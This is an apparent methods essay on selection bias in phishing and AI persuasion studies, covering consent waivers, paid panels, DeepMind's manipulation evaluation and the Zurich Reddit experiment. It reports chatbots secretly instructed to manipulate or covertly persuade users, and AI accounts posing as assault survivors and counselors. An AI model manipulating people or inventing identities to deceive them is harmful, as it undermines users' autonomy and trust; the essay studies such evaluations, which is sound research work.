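Matsuura and colleagues mainly examined who gets removed from such studies. Online surveys attract bots and people who rush through for the money, so researchers add questions to catch them. A demanding version hides an instruction in a long question. Matsuura and colleagues asked participants whether they had ever attended a lecture on information literacy, defined the term at length, and then told them to choose the third option. Anyone who skims the text gives an ordinary answer and fails.

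Researchers recruited 600 people, half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific, two websites that pay people to do small online tasks. They classed participants as dishonest if they finished in under three minutes or gave a meaningless answer to an open question. This excluded 41% of the Mechanical Turk group and 4% of the Prolific group. Among the rest, 34 of 177 people on Mechanical Turk and 122 of 286 on Prolific missed a hidden instruction. Discarding everyone who missed it would remove 19% of the honest participants on Mechanical Turk and 43% on Prolific.

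Matsuura and colleagues argue that people who fail attention checks are likely phishing victims, because someone who skims a question may skim an email as well. On Mechanical Turk, those who failed were less likely to have a college degree or to have worked in IT. About 65% of them had no IT experience, compared with 40% of those who passed. Removing them therefore leaves a sample with more education and IT experience than the one recruited.

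The evidence that screening changes the measured results is mixed. On Mechanical Turk, people who failed screening and those who passed differed significantly in how accurately they recognized phishing emails, but on Prolific they didn't. The two groups differed on genuine emails on both sites. The researchers found no consistent pattern in how screening affects results, so adding a few points to a screened result won't reliably correct it.

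On Mechanical Turk, participants who failed the check also reported safer security habits than those who passed. Matsuura and colleagues take this to mean that a person can know the right habits and still fall for a scam through carelessness. A more mundane explanation is that careless respondents tend to choose answers that make them look good.

Dropping all screening would make the public look better at spotting scams than it is. Many of the dishonest participants on Mechanical Turk called every email phishing, which gives a perfect score on the phishing emails. A sensible compromise is to remove people whose answers are clearly fake, keep those who were only inattentive, and report the results with and without them.

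### Employees

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails for security training. Researchers who work with an employer can therefore test people who never volunteered for a study and don't know that a particular email is a test. This removes the selection bias that comes from individual consent, and often greatly reduces recipients' awareness of being tested.

*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a phishing simulation at a Norwegian hospital, compared the clicks of 819 people but had survey data from only 62 of them (8%). The click data include people who would never have filled in a questionnaire. The researchers therefore base their main conclusion on the clicks and treat the survey analyses as exploratory. Diaz and colleagues found with the students at Maryland that people who answer a survey after a phishing test can have a very different click rate from those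 who don't.

Other workplace studies include *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment on the staff of a government ministry. Heiding and Lermen also cite simulations in which Weinz and others tested employees of three organizations, comparing traditional phishing emails with ones that used QR codes or were written by an LLM. If the messages make similar offers, such a comparison is more useful for judging what AI adds than the university study's single spam email.

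Whether employees are a good sample depends on whom the claim is about. If a hospital wants to know how many of its staff would click a phishing link, and tests all of them, selection bias is close to zero. Applying the result to the public introduces bias, because workplace tests leave out nearly all retired people, who are a large part of the age group that lost $7.7 billion in the FBI's 2025 complaint data. They also miss people looking for work, who might be especially vulnerable to a fake job offer, and self-employed people, who have no security department to ask.

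Employees may also behave differently at home. At work, email filters are usually stricter, a colleague can give a second opinion, and the typical test email imitates a notice from the IT department. A fake message from a grandchild in trouble reaches people in private and appeals to different feelings, so someone who never clicks on the test email could still send money in response to it.

The employers are also a selected group. One that lets researchers test its staff and publish the results probably takes security seriously and may have trained its staff for years, which would lower the click rate. Another might invite researchers because of a recent disaster. Testing more people in the same organization doesn't correct this bias. A study of 10,000 people at one company reflects only that employer's training, filters and habits, so it may be less informative about workplaces in general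 than a study of 100 people at each of 20 companies.

Frequent testing can make staff aware that they are being tested, which researchers were trying to avoid. If staff get a fake phishing email every month, they learn what the tests look like and may start watching for them. The click rate would then fall without anyone becoming much better at recognizing a criminal's email. An evaluator could check this by comparing employees who have had many tests with recent hires, though new staff also differ in other ways, such as not yet knowing what a normal company email looks like.

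Employees also have less freedom than volunteers to object. Their employer usually decides whether to run the test, and they may worry that a click will count against them. In the ministry experiment, the researchers told everyone the next day that the emails were fake and that entering personal details would have no consequences. This reassurance was useful, but the institution giving it was also their employer and had just deceived them.

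### Testing the public under a waiver

Researchers can ask an ethics board to waive consent so they can test people outside workplaces without warning them. Supporters argue that realistic phishing tests meet the US conditions described earlier, because asking for permission would alert people and spoil the result, and the knowledge gained could help protect everyone. Researchers can keep the risk low by protecting people's data, letting them opt out before the study begins, and debriefing them about the deception afterwards.

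The best-known test of this argument is an experiment by Jagatic and others at Indiana University, published in 2007. The researchers sent students phishing emails without their consent. Some appeared to come from a friend, whom the researchers had identified from social media, and others from a stranger. The emails linked to a fake university website that asked for a password, and the university's systems checked whether the password was real. The ethics board had approved the study and expected "minimal to no real harm".

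The experiment had 921 recipients and used the names of 810 other people as senders. The researchers set up a blog for the debriefing and received 440 comments, mostly negative, before they closed it to new ones. Many of the students thought that malicious software had infected their own or a friend's computer. Angry people are more likely to comment, so we can't use the blog to estimate what share of the students objected. But the comments do show that the board overlooked the harm of making people worry about their friends and their computers.

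In *Anticipating Experimental Risks Using Surveys*, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014) tried to measure objections more systematically. They asked 3,539 Mechanical Turk workers for their views on the Indiana design, which they described as a proposal. About 47% would not want someone they cared about to be included, and 31% said the researchers shouldn't be allowed to go ahead. 57% would allow it, though more than half of these said "with caution". An ethics board that had seen these answers would at least have known that the study was likely to cause anger.

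Respondents were much more tolerant of deception within a paid task. Only 7% would have stopped a study in which researchers showed online workers a fake warning and hid the purpose until afterwards. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo note that their own team helped run this study and wrote its description, which may have made it sound better. But the gap between 7% and 31% is large and suggests that people object less when the person deceived has at least agreed to take part in something.

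Evidence about whether participants object to these studies is also subject to selection bias. Of 135 respondents who said they had taken part in the fake-warning study, only one thought it should not have gone ahead. But workers who resented being deceived may have left Mechanical Turk before the survey, as the researchers note. The respondents were also used to taking part in research for money, so the general public might be less forgiving.

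### Objections that debriefing does not answer

The main argument against a waiver is about respect for people, so it applies even when the risk is low. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* argues that debriefing can't undo a deception or supply consent after the fact. Debriefing can correct a false belief, calm someone down and let them withdraw their data, but the person has still taken part in an experiment they had no chance to refuse.

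Finn and Jakobsson have questioned whether to debrief people at all, and say there is no recognized absolute right to know the truth. CAIDA's *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* criticizes their paper. One could argue that a person who deleted a test email suffers no harm until a researcher tells them it was part of an experiment. But if nobody tells the recipients, they can't complain or withdraw, and the study will appear to have upset no one. Researchers would also lose their only way of discovering harms like the ones at Indiana.

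The friends whose names appeared on the Indiana emails are a harder case. They received no email they could delete, and the experiment may have damaged the recipients' trust in them. An evaluator who tests AI-written messages that imitate relatives would face the same problem. Using invented senders avoids it, but the test then leaves out impersonation of people the recipient knows, which is one of the more worrying uses of AI.

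A partial solution is to announce before the study that some people will get test emails over the coming year, and let anyone opt out. Selection bias stays small if few people do. By the two-group formula given earlier, if 5% opt out, the bias can't exceed five percentage points, however different those people are. If a study instead recruits 1% of the population as volunteers, the bias can be as large as 99 points.

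Opt-outs work partly because many people don't read the notice and so stay in the sample. They may be the same inattentive people whom Matsuura and colleagues want researchers to keep. Including them improves the estimate, but it means the people most likely to be fooled are also the least likely to have made a real choice about taking part.

Bit by Bit's *Informed consent* lists other options between full consent and none, such as asking a sample of the people concerned or seeking permission from a third party. For a phishing test, researchers could describe the plan to a few hundred people similar to the intended recipients and drop it if too many object. The recipients themselves would still have no choice, but the researchers would be less likely to overlook what they might mind. The researchers would have to exclude the people they had asked, because those people would know about the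 test.

Letting people withdraw their data after debriefing can introduce a new bias. Suppose 200 of 1,000 recipients click, then 30 of those who clicked withdraw out of embarrassment and 10 of those who didn't click also withdraw. The click rate falls from 20% to 17.7% (170 of 960). The effect may be much smaller in practice. In the fake-warning study, only four of the 769 participants who answered the ethics questions withheld their data. But those participants had signed up for a paid task, and members of the public who hadn't agreed to take part in anything might be more likely to withdraw.

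Approval from an ethics board also doesn't settle whether a study is legal. In the United States, a 2021 Supreme Court decision narrowed the main computer crime law, and in 2022 the Department of Justice announced a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under it. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that researchers have paid much less attention to fraud law. A university with a waiver to send deceptive emails to strangers should therefore also consult a lawyer.

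Even with a waiver, researchers have to choose the addresses. The Indiana researchers sent emails in a friend's name, so they could include only students whose friends they could identify online. A test of the general public would need a list that includes isolated and elderly people, and no university has one. Criminals can use addresses from data breaches, but researchers who did the same would be contacting people who had already lost control of their data. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo planned to email victims of password breaches just to ask their opinion of research that used the stolen data. They had approval and had finished their preparations, but abandoned the study when a survey showed how strongly people objected to such emails.

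## Recruiting participants for persuasion and manipulation tests

Researchers can run a phishing test without the recipients' knowledge because a web server logs the clicks. Changes of opinion aren't recorded automatically, so researchers usually ask people for their views before and after they talk with a chatbot, and people have to agree to answer. According to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), nearly all the evidence that chatbots can persuade comes from experiments that pay people to discuss a particular political topic.

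### Who joins a paid panel

Researchers recruit many of these participants through paid online panels such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Members answer questions about themselves and then choose from the studies they qualify for. The pay is modest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid Prolific members about £12 an hour for one set of experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants had to be at least 18, speak fluent English and be free during set four-hour windows.

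Such rules exclude children, and the format excludes people who are rarely online or who find typing difficult. Panels probably include few people who are having a breakdown. But people who can't leave the house or hold a regular job can do panel work, so lonely or unwell people could be more common on panels than in the general population.

Manipulation tests filter participants further because they usually hide something from them. Prolific's *What are deception studies?* explains that members can be invited to deception studies only if they have already said they are comfortable with them. Members can't tell beforehand which studies involve deception. The site's examples include telling someone that an AI bot is another participant and promising a bonus that may not be real.

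The rule removes people who object to being deceived, and it's hard to say which way that biases the results. Some of them may be suspicious by nature and difficult to manipulate, while others may object because someone has already cheated them. Researchers could check by running a persuasion experiment without deception on members who accepted the condition and members who refused it. But that would not measure the effect of the question itself, because everyone who says yes learns from it that they may be deceived in a future study.

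### Google DeepMind's manipulation test

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger, whereas ordinary persuasion can also work by giving someone good reasons.

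Each participant gave an initial view, on a scale from 0 to 100, on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the first, people had at least five exchanges with a model that had secret instructions to promote one option through manipulation. In the second, the model had the same secret goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive. In the third, people read flip cards that favored one option instead of talking to the AI. Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

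The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side ended up on the side that the model or the cards promoted.

| Topic | Flip cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the AI changed significantly more minds than the cards did, and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. On health, only the version told to manipulate did better than the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were more persuasive than the cards on the other topics, so the weak result for health may reflect better cards as well as a less persuasive AI. Since the cards were also one-sided, the test measures what a conversation adds to biased reading material, which is less than the full effect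 of being manipulated.

People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the finance test, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative version of the AI invested some of a small bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. The AI had no significant effect on donations to a policy group or spending on a supplement.

Akbulut and colleagues also had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt. It found them in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version. But the two versions changed about the same number of people's minds, so counting manipulative replies is a poor substitute for testing with people.

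#### Differences between countries

Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise tests. Seven of the 12 tests comparing the UK with the US showed no significant difference. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one place may not hold in another.

That is right for absolute rates, such as the share of people who donate. But these tests pooled the people who talked to the AI with the people who read the cards, so they can't show whether the AI's effect varied by country. If people in India were more willing to donate whether they had talked to the AI or read the cards, the tests would give the same result. In the policy and health tests, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action even though fewer of them strengthened their existing view.

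The topics also differed, which may explain part of the gap. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies and a national minimum wage, while British participants discussed private schools and high-speed rail. Crowd workers may also be less typical of the population in one country than in another. Researchers would need to compare the AI with the cards separately in each country to find out whether the AI's effect varies.

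#### Real harm and vulnerable people

Nobody in these experiments could lose much. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, the bonuses were worth a few dollars, and participants watched a debriefing video. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in a human experiment would be indefensible, and they hope that small ostensible harms can indicate larger ones.

An ethical experiment has to stop well short of the harm that regulators care about most. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Akbulut and colleagues left tests of techniques that exploit vulnerable people to future work. They also didn't test conversations about mental health, companionship or romance, where a manipulative chatbot could probably do the most damage.

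### Debaters, canvassers and donations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how persuasive 19 language models were on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate. These results compare methods, so applying them outside the sample requires only that the order of the methods, or the ratio between their effects, be similar there.

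The 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 6,923 Prolific members for text conversations about British policies or a charity, without saying whether the other party was human. On a 100-point scale, AI moved people's views about 13 points further toward its side than a neutral chat did. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved them about 8 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. In the charity test, each participant could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

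The policy experiments drew on 4,055 people who had about four conversations each, so returning participants supplied much of the data. The researchers also removed anyone who failed an engagement check, which can exclude careless people, as it did in the phishing studies. However, AI's advantage over humans also appeared in people's first sessions and was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined.

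This is good evidence that the comparison between AI and people holds for many kinds of panel members. It is weaker evidence about people outside the panel, because a 70-year-old who takes online surveys may be very different from one who never would. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who wouldn't choose to have such conversations may respond differently.

### Why the sample may hardly matter

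*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) is the basis for a serious argument that concern about panels is overdone. Coppock and colleagues took 27 survey experiments that other researchers had run on nationally representative samples and repeated them on online convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit. The results were very similar across 101,745 responses, even though the two sets of samples clearly included different kinds of people.

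Under the two-group formula, even if a panel leaves out 99.9% of the public, the bias in a treatment effect is close to zero when the treatment affects panel members and everyone else about equally. Coppock and colleagues found mostly uniform effects in their experiments.

In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot argued openly against people's views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's views vary) and opponents by 0.22. Supporters outnumbered opponents by nearly two to one, and the average effect was 0.36. If the two groups had been the same size, the average would have been about 0.32, so the imbalance changed the result by only about a tenth.

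A paid panel is therefore probably good enough to support a claim about how far a short conversation moves ordinary political opinions. The argument for using one is much less convincing for the harms that worry people most.

#### Rare and severe harm

Suppose a chatbot's bad advice would lead one person in 10,000 to stop taking a vital medicine. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen people would have a 37% chance of including nobody who was susceptible. If it did include one, and that person stopped taking the medicine, researchers couldn't distinguish the case from a coincidence.

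Repeating the experiment on a different sample wouldn't reveal the problem either. The average effect would be 0.01 percentage points in a perfect sample and zero in one that left out every susceptible person. The results would be almost identical, so a comparison like Coppock and colleagues' would look very reassuring.

Ethical safeguards can have the same effect as excluding people. In a pilot, Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, and to drop the argument as soon as a user showed any distress. This was clearly the right thing to do, but users who showed distress stayed in the sample without receiving the treatment, so the pilot can't show how the argument would have affected them.

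#### Long relationships with a chatbot

The typical persuasion experiment lasts minutes, but some people talk to the same chatbot every day for months and may come to trust it as they would a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective.

Velez and colleagues had people use a chatbot for four weeks before it tried to persuade anyone. Trust in it rose only slightly during that time, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The later covert persuasion had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who trusted the chatbot and 0.021 on the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

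Longer studies also lose more people. Of the 4,423 people who enrolled, 2,566 (58%) answered the final survey about three months later. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. People who keep talking to a chatbot for the money may not become attached to it in the same way as someone who has nobody else to talk to.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations and found that AI's effect on policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation therefore seems to do little lasting damage. It is still unknown whether the effects of hundreds of conversations would add up, or whether people would get used to the chatbot's opinions and ignore them.

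### Assigned and chosen exposure

Persuasion experiments normally assign participants to talk with a chatbot. In ordinary life, people choose whether to discuss politics with one, and most rarely do. Velez and colleagues measured how much this difference changes the result in a sample recruited through official voter lists in California, Florida and South Dakota.

The researchers sent 4.97 million invitations, and fewer than one person in a thousand enrolled. Because the voter lists record some facts about every voter, the researchers could compare the people who finished with everyone else.

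| | All registered voters | Invited | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 39.3% | 43.1% | 51.1% |
| Republicans | 31.3% | 26.3% | 16.7% |
| Voted in 2022 | 48.2% | 45.5% | 62.5% |
| Aged 65 or over | 29.0% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Black (Florida only) | 12.4% | 11.0% | 6.2% |

Some of the selection happened before anyone could decline to take part. The researchers could invite only voters with an email address on file, and they left out nearly all Yahoo addresses because messages to them might not arrive. This may partly explain why older voters were underrepresented among those invited.

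After the first four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each participant's view on basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each participant's view.

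Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a ballot proposal for payments of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. Everyone came from the same pool of recruits, so differences in who signed up don't explain the tenfold gap. Even with an excellent sample, an evaluator could greatly overstate the danger by requiring every participant to have the conversation.

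#### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The most obvious explanation is that few people had conversations in which basic income came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group. After five weeks, only a third of that group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

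Limited exposure explains a factor of about two in this gap, and a factor of about five remains. The secret instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who heard the chatbot argue against their view. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the argument reached, a fifth of 0.36.

Differences between the conversations probably explain much of the remaining gap. The covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The open conversation also came immediately before people gave their final opinion. Among people who had a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. These people selected themselves by what they talked about, so the figure is only suggestive.

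The pilot on social media supports this reading. It also used secret instructions, but the researchers paid participants to discuss the subject. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the later covert campaign. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was undetectable after nine.

In some respects, the field experiment still favored persuasion more than ordinary life does. Participants had to hold ten conversations a week to get paid, and the researchers chose an issue that few people have firm views on. But the researchers also told participants beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more cautious. Velez and colleagues also changed only the model's instructions, whereas a determined company might train a model to persuade.

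#### When people seek out the harm

Letting people choose what they discuss with a chatbot probably reduces the harm from political persuasion, because those who bring up politics tend to be the most interested in it and, as Velez and colleagues note, the hardest to sway. The same choice could increase other harms.

Suppose that 2% of adults would choose to spend hours every night with a companion chatbot, and that this would make one in ten of them seriously ill. If the other 98% did the same, only one in a thousand of them would become seriously ill. An experiment that assigned nightly conversations to a random sample of adults would find that the conversations made about 0.3% of people ill (0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%). Among the people who choose to use such chatbots, the rate would be 10%, more than thirty times as high. If the sample included nobody from the 2%, the measured rate would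 be about 0.1%.

The experiment with the random sample correctly estimates what would happen if everyone used the chatbot. A better design for measuring the effect on people who choose long conversations would first ask people whether they want such conversations, then randomly give access to half of those who do. An ethics board would have to approve giving vulnerable people something that might make them ill.

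### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers can study people who choose their own conversations by joining a forum where they already argue. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, others challenge it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to reply to posts there without telling anyone. In their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they say that studies of paid workers who know researchers are watching may not reflect how persuasion works in real life.

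Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts commented on 1,061 posts, which the researchers had randomly divided among three versions of the system. The first worked only from the post. The second also used the poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third was further trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies and a model picked the best.

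The version with personal details earned a delta 18% of the time, the basic version 17%, the third version 9% and human comments 3%. Personal details made almost no measurable difference, and the large difference was between AI and people. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned posts to AI or human replies. They compared the best of 16 AI drafts with everything that people had posted in direct reply, including careless one-line comments.

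Skipping consent still left the researchers with a selected sample. People who post on ChangeMyView have invited strangers to change their minds, which sets them apart from most of the public. The researchers then discarded every post that someone later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061. If the three groups were of similar size, those 478 posts produced about 70 deltas, a rate of about 15%. If none of the discarded posts would have produced a delta, the rate would have been under 7%. Some posters may also have been bots, and Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticizes the lack of controls for them, as well as for trolls and deleted posts.

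#### The objections and the outcome

The main objection to the Reddit experiment was that nobody had agreed to take part. The bots also invented personal histories. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, they posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a counselor for traumatized people and a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement, among others. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content, but someone who confided in the supposed survivor would still have been deceived into confiding in a machine.

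The university's ethics committee had approved the study. According to Search Engine Journal, the forum's moderators said the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without seeking approval again. The university stood by its approval, although the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

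Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly.

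The case shows that waiving consent is harder to justify when a test involves more than a click. Recipients of a fake phishing email can delete it, while these posters spent time arguing in good faith about things they cared about. The deception also may not have been necessary. The forum could have announced that AI accounts would take part over the coming months and let members opt out, though some people might then have suspected every unfamiliar account.

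### What companies can see

Companies that run chatbots have records of conversations that real users chose to have. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 conversations between its chatbot Claude and US users in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or around 25 conversations, users asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Claude therefore had few direct opportunities to tell people how to vote, even shortly before a national election.

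Such records let researchers measure exposure without recruiting anyone, and they include people who would never join a panel. Researchers could use the same approach to count conversations in which users seem suicidal, delusional or heavily dependent on the chatbot. But the company sees only what people type, and it usually can't verify their condition or what happened to them afterward.

When a condition is rare, even a low error rate can make most flags wrong. If 100 of a company's 100,000 users are in crisis, an automated check might catch 90 of them but also wrongly flag 0.2% of the other users. That adds about 200 people, so fewer than a third of the flags are correct. The company could contact everyone flagged to find out who is in crisis, but those who replied would again be a selected group. The ten people the check missed may be those who hide their distress, and the company would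 not contact them.

Records alone also can't show that a chatbot caused the harm. People may talk to it for hours because they are already lonely, so comparing heavy users with light users would wrongly attribute some of that loneliness to the chatbot. Records may also miss the gravest outcomes, such as a user's death, because the conversations stop just as they do when a user gets bored.

A company could avoid part of this problem by randomly giving some users a version that, for example, suggests taking a break after an hour. Because the assignment is random, a later difference in usage would be an effect of that version on real users. But to learn whether users' health had improved, the company would have to ask them or get their medical records. Both normally require consent, which would bring back the selection bias that the company had avoided by using usage records.

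### Simulated victims

Critics of the Reddit experiment argued that the researchers did not need to deceive real people. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*, the moderators pointed to a study in which OpenAI had used a simulated version of ChangeMyView. Researchers can go further and have one language model play the victim while another tries to manipulate it. This requires no consent, and the model can play a frightened teenager or a confused pensioner without putting a real one at risk.

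Akbulut and colleagues ran tests with simulated participants alongside their tests on people. They gave the simulated participants different levels of knowledge and resistance, and counted how often the replies contained manipulative tactics.

| Version of the AI | Talking to people | Talking to simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |

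The rates were more than twice as high with simulated participants. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to real and simulated participants behaving differently in conversation. But the simulations also let them instruct the AI to act more adversarially than they could accept in a study of real people, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using simulated participants. Either way, an evaluator with only the simulations would have greatly overestimated how often the AI manipulates people.

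The version told to manipulate did so more often than the other version with both real and simulated participants, and the ratio between them was similar (3.4 with people and 2.9 in the simulations). Simulations may therefore be useful for comparing models, or for finding bad behavior that researchers can then look for in real conversations. But this one agreement doesn't establish much, because a model told to manipulate should do so more often whoever it is talking to.

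Simulations are much less useful for measuring whether manipulation works. Akbulut and colleagues instructed one simulated character to know little about the subject and to tend to accept the assistant's advice. If that character gives in, the result mainly reflects those instructions. They could make the character more realistic by copying how vulnerable people respond to manipulation, but they would first need records of such conversations with real people.

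## Measuring and bounding the gap between participants and everyone else

Selection bias, under the two-group formula, is the share of people a test left out multiplied by the difference between them and the participants. Researchers usually know the share because they know how many people they invited. The difference is harder to measure, though they can sometimes estimate it from people who were slow to join or from records that cover everyone. In other cases, they can only calculate how large it would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

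### Early and late joiners

The easiest check uses the date each person replied. Someone who signs up only after the third reminder almost didn't take part, so late joiners may resemble the people who never joined. If 8% of the first hundred volunteers click on a phishing email and 14% of the last hundred do, people who never volunteered may click even more often. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) presents a correction based on this idea, which extrapolates from early and late respondents to people who never respond and needs data only on respondents.

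UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British volunteers, shows a similar gradient. Its members as a whole die at a much lower rate than other people their age. According to *Genetic influence on within-person longitudinal change in anthropometric traits*, members who came back for repeat measurements had a death rate about 70% lower than members who came once. Part of that difference may arise because members who had died or fallen gravely ill couldn't come back.

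Evaluators can also compare accuracy across groups that range from easy to hard to label. In the study of Twitter users' politics described earlier, accuracy was highest for politicians, lower for self-declared partisans and lowest for more ordinary users. A deanonymization test could compare people who display their real name on their profile with people who inadvertently revealed it once in an old comment.

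All these comparisons assume that the trend continues among people who never enter the sample. It may not, so it is better to observe those people directly.

### Records that cover everyone

Phishing tests can measure this gap even when people refuse to answer any questions. The Norwegian hospital study, *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, is a small example. The researchers invited about 830 staff to fill in a questionnaire on phishing and other security habits. A random half got a version with an extra message meant to make them notice where their behavior contradicted their beliefs. The researchers then sent the same fake phishing email to everyone with a working address. The click data include 66 people who had filled in the questionnaire, four more than the survey analysis used.

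| Staff | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in the ordinary questionnaire | 22 of 34 | 65% |
| Filled in the version with the extra message | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Did not fill in either | 396 of 753 | 53% |

The fairest comparison excludes people who saw the extra message, because it was meant to reduce clicking. The remaining respondents clicked 12 percentage points more often than the staff who didn't respond. Because there were only 34 of these respondents, their true click rate could be anywhere from about 29 points higher than that of the other staff to 4 points lower. The gap among students at Maryland was 24 points in the same direction, but the hospital's figures are too imprecise to confirm that finding.

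The timing of the survey also matters. Hospital staff answered questions about phishing before the email arrived, which may have changed how they treated it. The Maryland students were surveyed afterwards, so having clicked may have influenced who answered. A cleaner design would invite people to a study unrelated to phishing, record who agrees, and later send the test email to everyone invited. This would require a waiver of consent or an employer's cooperation.

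Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, used much the same design in medicine. They had a waiver to read the records of 2,202 patients at a US veterans' hospital who were due to have a first prostate biopsy. Staff had also asked these patients to join a separate study that required a blood sample and written consent, and 1,238 agreed. The biopsies found cancer in 58% of the patients who consented and 69% of those who didn't. A study limited to consenting patients would have understated the overall rate, which was 63%.

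The gap remained after adjustment for age, race, test results and other recorded traits. Zheng and colleagues estimate that the odds of cancer among patients who consented were 0.41 times the odds among those who did not. This is hard to reconcile with their separate estimates for Black patients (0.78) and non-Black patients (0.53), because an overall ratio should normally fall between the two. The raw percentages are probably a safer guide to the size of the gap.

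#### No consistent direction

Researchers can't assume that volunteers are always healthier, or always more trusting, than people who decline, so they may not know whether their estimate is too high or too low. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies that had sought permission to use medical records. About two-thirds of the 161,604 eligible patients agreed. All six studies that compared the health of participants and non-participants found differences, but participants had more illness or disability in two of them and less in two others.

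Records from a Swiss hospital also contradict the idea that volunteers are healthier than other people. *REPRESENT* covers more than 40,000 patients admitted in one year, 64% of whom did not give general consent to research. Those who consented were more likely to have cancer or chronic heart disease, but less likely to have dementia. For someone studying fraud, the shortage of dementia patients would matter most, and comparing overall health wouldn't reveal it.

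UK Biobank provides the best-known evidence that volunteers are healthier than the general population. It invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.45% joined. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) compared them with the general population. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of participants smoked, compared with 22% nationally. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate was 46.2% lower for male participants and 55.5% lower for female participants. Yet male participants of every age were more likely than other men to be diagnosed with prostate cancer, perhaps because health-conscious men have more tests. The direction of the bias can therefore differ between outcomes, even among the same volunteers. A finding that volunteers click on fewer phishing emails wouldn't show that they are also harder to persuade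 to hand over their savings.

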